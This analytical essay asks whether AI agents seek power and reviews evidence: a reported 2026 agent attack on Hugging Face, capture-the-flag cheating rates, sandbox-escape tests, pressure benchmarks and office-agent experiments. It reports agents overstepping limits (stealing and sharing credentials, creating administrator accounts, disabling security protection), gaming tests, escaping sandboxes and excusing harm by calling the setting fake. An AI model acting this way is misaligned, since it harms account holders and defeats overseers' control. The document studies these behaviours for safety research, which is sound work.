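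A single use of a token looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, one has to see what the agent does when the circumstances change:

| Circumstance | Access for one task | Access stockpiled for later | Access for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an easy, permitted way to do the task | Ignores the token | May take it anyway | Takes it anyway |
| The task is finished | Stops using the token | Keeps a copy, or creates a spare account | Keeps it and looks for more |
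| Getting the token would ruin the task | Leaves it | Usually leaves it | May accept the loss |

The agent's written reasoning is also useful, but it is weaker evidence than any of these because models sometimes give a convenient account of their actions. It also matters whether the agent can store credentials between runs. Many agents remember nothing once a run ends, so they can stockpile credentials only by saving them in external storage.

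Ben has the same complaint in all three cases, because he agreed to none of them, but each calls for a different response. If agents take access only when they are stuck, developers can give them a proper way to get it or to give up on the task. If agents stockpile access, somebody has to find the copies and revoke them. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would probably not be fit to use.

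### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence about their motives than most. OpenAI says they were cheating on a test and that training had made this more likely. When it reviewed how it had trained the research model behind most of the attack, it found tasks that had rewarded agents for bypassing restrictions. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to make a social media post show a particular update time, which its interface didn't allow, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

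On this account, the agents had learned to take access for the task in front of them. One of Anthropic's experiments supports this account. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and made the break-ins easy, so that the results would depend on willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This result comes from only one modified model and has an error range of about 26% to 52%, but it suggests that learning to cheat can be enough to produce such an attack.

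The independent investigators' findings fit this explanation less neatly. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the test's scorer or access to it
- 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts
- 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials
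- 44 were exploring opportunistically
- 21 wanted to help other agents

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But about two thirds of the agents were labelled as having an interest in infrastructure and credentials beyond any particular need, which is close to the definition of power-seeking. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. One agent reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that "generic capabilities could be useful" for its peers.

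Credential sharing supports the same conclusion. Posting a working token for others doesn't help an agent finish its own task, and some agents even risked failing their own tasks to find things out for the rest. OpenAI suspects that this behavior came from training its models to work together through an official tool, and that the habit then spread to unapproved channels. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unapproved sharing increased sharply. Even if training explains the sharing, it is no less of a problem for the account holders, because once an agent had posted a person's token, hundreds of other agents could act in that person's name.

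Some access also outlasted its original use. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. The keys were in effect a stockpile, but it is less clear that the earlier agents meant to create one. They may have left the keys there only because nothing prompted them to clean up.

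There is little sign that the agents wanted access or control for its own sake. The agent that coordinated much of the wider effort hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test's target machines. When other agents found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack, even though the agents were by then deep inside Hugging Face's systems. Another agent realised it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials.

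Most plausibly, the agents gathered much more access than each needed, but for the narrow shared purpose of passing a test. It is unknown whether the research model would have done the same for other purposes. The agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't run the research model themselves, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to give it a solvable task and see whether it leaves Hugging Face alone.

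### Cheating in the AI Security Institute's tests

Tests can show how often agents exceed their limits, which individual incidents cannot. The broadest recent test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden to reach a goal by an unintended route. The institute used capture-the-flag exercises it already ran to measure hacking ability, and had another language model search the agents' reasoning and actions for unprompted attempts to cheat.

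The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so Sol's rate amounts to about 60 runs and Mythos Preview's to about 37. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The small differences among the three OpenAI models could be noise.

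Common forms of cheating in this study were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, gaining extra rights on the machine running the agent, and probing the test software for the answer. Searching for a solution doesn't involve unauthorised access, and the published rates don't separate it from cheating that does. The rates are also minimums, since AISI acknowledges that its monitor may have missed some attempts.

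The study counts against a simple version of the second premise. If capable agents took whatever helped them, cheating should rise with ability, but AISI found no clear trend across developers. It suspects the details of a model's training matter more. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They sometimes admitted the action but called it acceptable, possibly because they had sincerely misunderstood the rules.

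### One tendency or several?

If an agent has a general tendency to acquire access, that tendency should show up in different kinds of task. This can be checked for eight models, because Anthropic ran them through other simulated scenarios besides the Hugging Face one.

In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, defined as faking an identity, planting something malicious, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second scenario used ordinary software engineering, data engineering and system maintenance tasks that the models could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. There, Anthropic counted concrete attempts to get out.

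| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 does badly in both columns, and it seems fair to describe it as broadly willing to overstep. The other models don't follow a common pattern. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, while Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of escape attempts and a fairly low rate of severe harm. The rank correlation between the columns is exactly zero. The results look more like several separate habits than one general drive, although eight models are too few to rule out a common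 tendency. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the exact order of the models, because it depends on how the simulation works.

The table also qualifies Anthropic's report of progress. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag scenario, but worse than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and both Sonnet models. Only the sandbox results improve fairly steadily from older models to newer ones.

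Anthropic found similar unevenness when it placed newer models in the middle of the real incidents and looked at their next move. Opus 5 held back every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading its malicious package, about half the time where Opus 4.7 had discovered a real company's system, and almost never where the internal research model had begun on its neighbours' machines. Each trial covered a single move in a transcript that another model had written, so these figures don't predict how Opus 5 would behave from the start of a task. But the variation between incidents makes it hard to give a single rate at which a model respects other people's systems.

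### Pressure, and a tool that always works

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure agents' inclination separately from their ability. They gave each agent a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, that could supposedly complete it. The instructions forbade the harmful tool, and its description explained what damage it would do. Using it required no skill, so an agent's choice didn't depend on how well it could hack.

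There were 979 scenarios in computer security, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which covers behaviour such as copying itself and acquiring resources. The security scenarios included obtaining credentials and gaining extra privileges. Each trial went as follows:

1. The agent receives its task and tries the safe tool, which always returns an error. The message explains that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in anything the agent did.
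2. After up to 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gives up, a message arrives that increases the pressure.
3. Up to 12 such messages follow, each more urgent than the last and from senders as senior as board members.
4. The trial ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 trials. Averaged over all the models, agents used the harmful tool in 46.9% of trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0%. Without pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used it in only about 2.2% of trials, though Qwen 3 8B, a small model, did so in about 57.8%. These models are from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

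The 46.9% average also covers up to 13 rounds per agent, including one without pressure, and a lapse in any round counted as a failure. If the chance of a lapse were the same in every round, it would be slightly under 5%. The chance varied, though, since agents often gave in as soon as the pressure began.

One of the six kinds of pressure, an offer of more influence, authority and access to restricted information, bears directly on power-seeking. These offers made misuse more likely, but so did deadlines, financial losses, shortages of resources and the other kinds of pressure. Different families of models were sensitive to different kinds. If models wanted power for its own sake, the offers of power should have been especially effective. The results suggest that models give way to pressure in general, not especially to offers of power.

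OpenAI's o4-mini also used the harmful tool in only 15.8% of trials when the tool's name revealed the danger, but in 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave it a harmless name and left the warnings unchanged. In one example, they replaced "force privilege escalation" in the name with "enable direct log access". An agent that consistently wanted more access would have had as much reason to use the tool under either name. The result looks more like shallow caution that relies on alarming words than like power-seeking.

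### Ordinary work and insistent instructions

In March 2026 the security company Irregular published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which describes experiments on office work at an invented company. Two of the three scenarios involve gaining access.

In one case, a user asked for a fact found only in a restricted report on the company's internal website. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which had an ordinary employee's login. The analyst found that only administrators could open the report and apologised. The lead agent kept pushing, and in some runs the analyst eventually got in as an administrator. The user had asked for the information, but the company had decided that ordinary employees should not see it.

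In the other case, an agent on a backup server had to download a file that the security software blocked. In most runs, the agent probably stopped there. In one run, it came across an administrator's password in a file unrelated to the job and used it, without the administrator's consent, to switch off the protection and download the blocked file, which was malicious.

Nobody had told either agent to break in, and Irregular calls such agents "threat actors". That label seems too strong given their instructions. The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have others work around any obstacle. The backup agent was told not to accept errors for any reason. An agent that overrides a restriction after such orders may be obeying without enough judgment rather than seeking power.

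Irregular defends these prompts as standard practice, with some justification, because people do write such prompts to make agents more reliable. The experiments show that an ordinary task and an insistent prompt can be enough for an agent to gain access without consent. Irregular reports neither how often this happens nor a comparison with calmer instructions, so the experiments don't show how much the prompt contributed.

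### Impossible tasks and obvious simulations

Several of these tests block the permitted route. In PropensityBench the safe tool always fails, and in Anthropic's scenarios the solution is out of bounds. This is an efficient way to study rare behaviour, but it shows only what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly. To estimate how often agents overstep in practice, we also need to know how often they face such tasks. If an agent oversteps in 31% of impossible tasks, and one task in 100 is impossible, the overall rate is about 0.3%. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its scenarios arise in real use.

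Impossible tasks are also the worst place to look for a general tendency to seek power, because a stubborn agent and a power-seeking one both have a reason to take the credential, as in the invented example with the 60% and 90% rates. The AI Security Institute's exercises are more informative, since most of them presumably had a legitimate solution, even if the agent couldn't always find it. But the institute's most extreme case of cheating came from an exercise that somebody had accidentally made impossible. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert.

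Some models also recognise that they are in a test, which can distort the results. They may behave better than usual if they suspect an examiner is watching, or worse if they conclude that nobody is real. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, every model that did something severely harmful had expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its severely harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but claimed that the people were bots or actors.

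The models were right that the environment was a simulation, with another AI playing the people. Anthropic can't easily tell whether the models had good reason to infer this or were using it as an excuse. In Anthropic's July incidents, Mythos 5 made the same claim about real systems, so a correct guess in the laboratory is only partly reassuring. The auditor that ran the scenarios was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates of such behaviour.

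Differences in ability also make models harder to compare. An agent that can't get past a login may look well behaved only because it failed. The AI Security Institute reduces this problem by counting attempts, but a weak model may not notice the opportunity. PropensityBench and Anthropic's Hugging Face scenario reduce it further by supplying an easy route to the forbidden action. This makes them less realistic, because real systems don't usually offer such a route.

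### A test that could tell the difference

A better test of power-seeking would vary whether the agent needs the access. Suppose researchers put Ben's token on a machine and gave the same agent a series of jobs. Some jobs would require only the agent's own access. Others would require the token, but the agent could ask Ben and get an answer within a minute. The rest would have no permitted way to finish. Afterwards, the researchers would leave the agent running with no jobs left and check whether it had kept the token, passed it on or looked for other tokens.

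If an agent used the token only when it was stuck, its problem would be stubbornness. The evidence of power-seeking would be much stronger if the agent also took the token when it didn't need it, or stored a copy after finishing the work. The researchers would have to repeat the test with many unrelated jobs to show that the tendency was general and not limited to security exercises.

They should also vary whether Ben consents. In half the runs, he would have left a clear note allowing the agent to use the token for that job, and in the other half there would be no note. If the agent used the token equally often in both halves, then Ben's consent made no difference to it. That would be a serious finding even if the agent never kept a copy or looked for another token.
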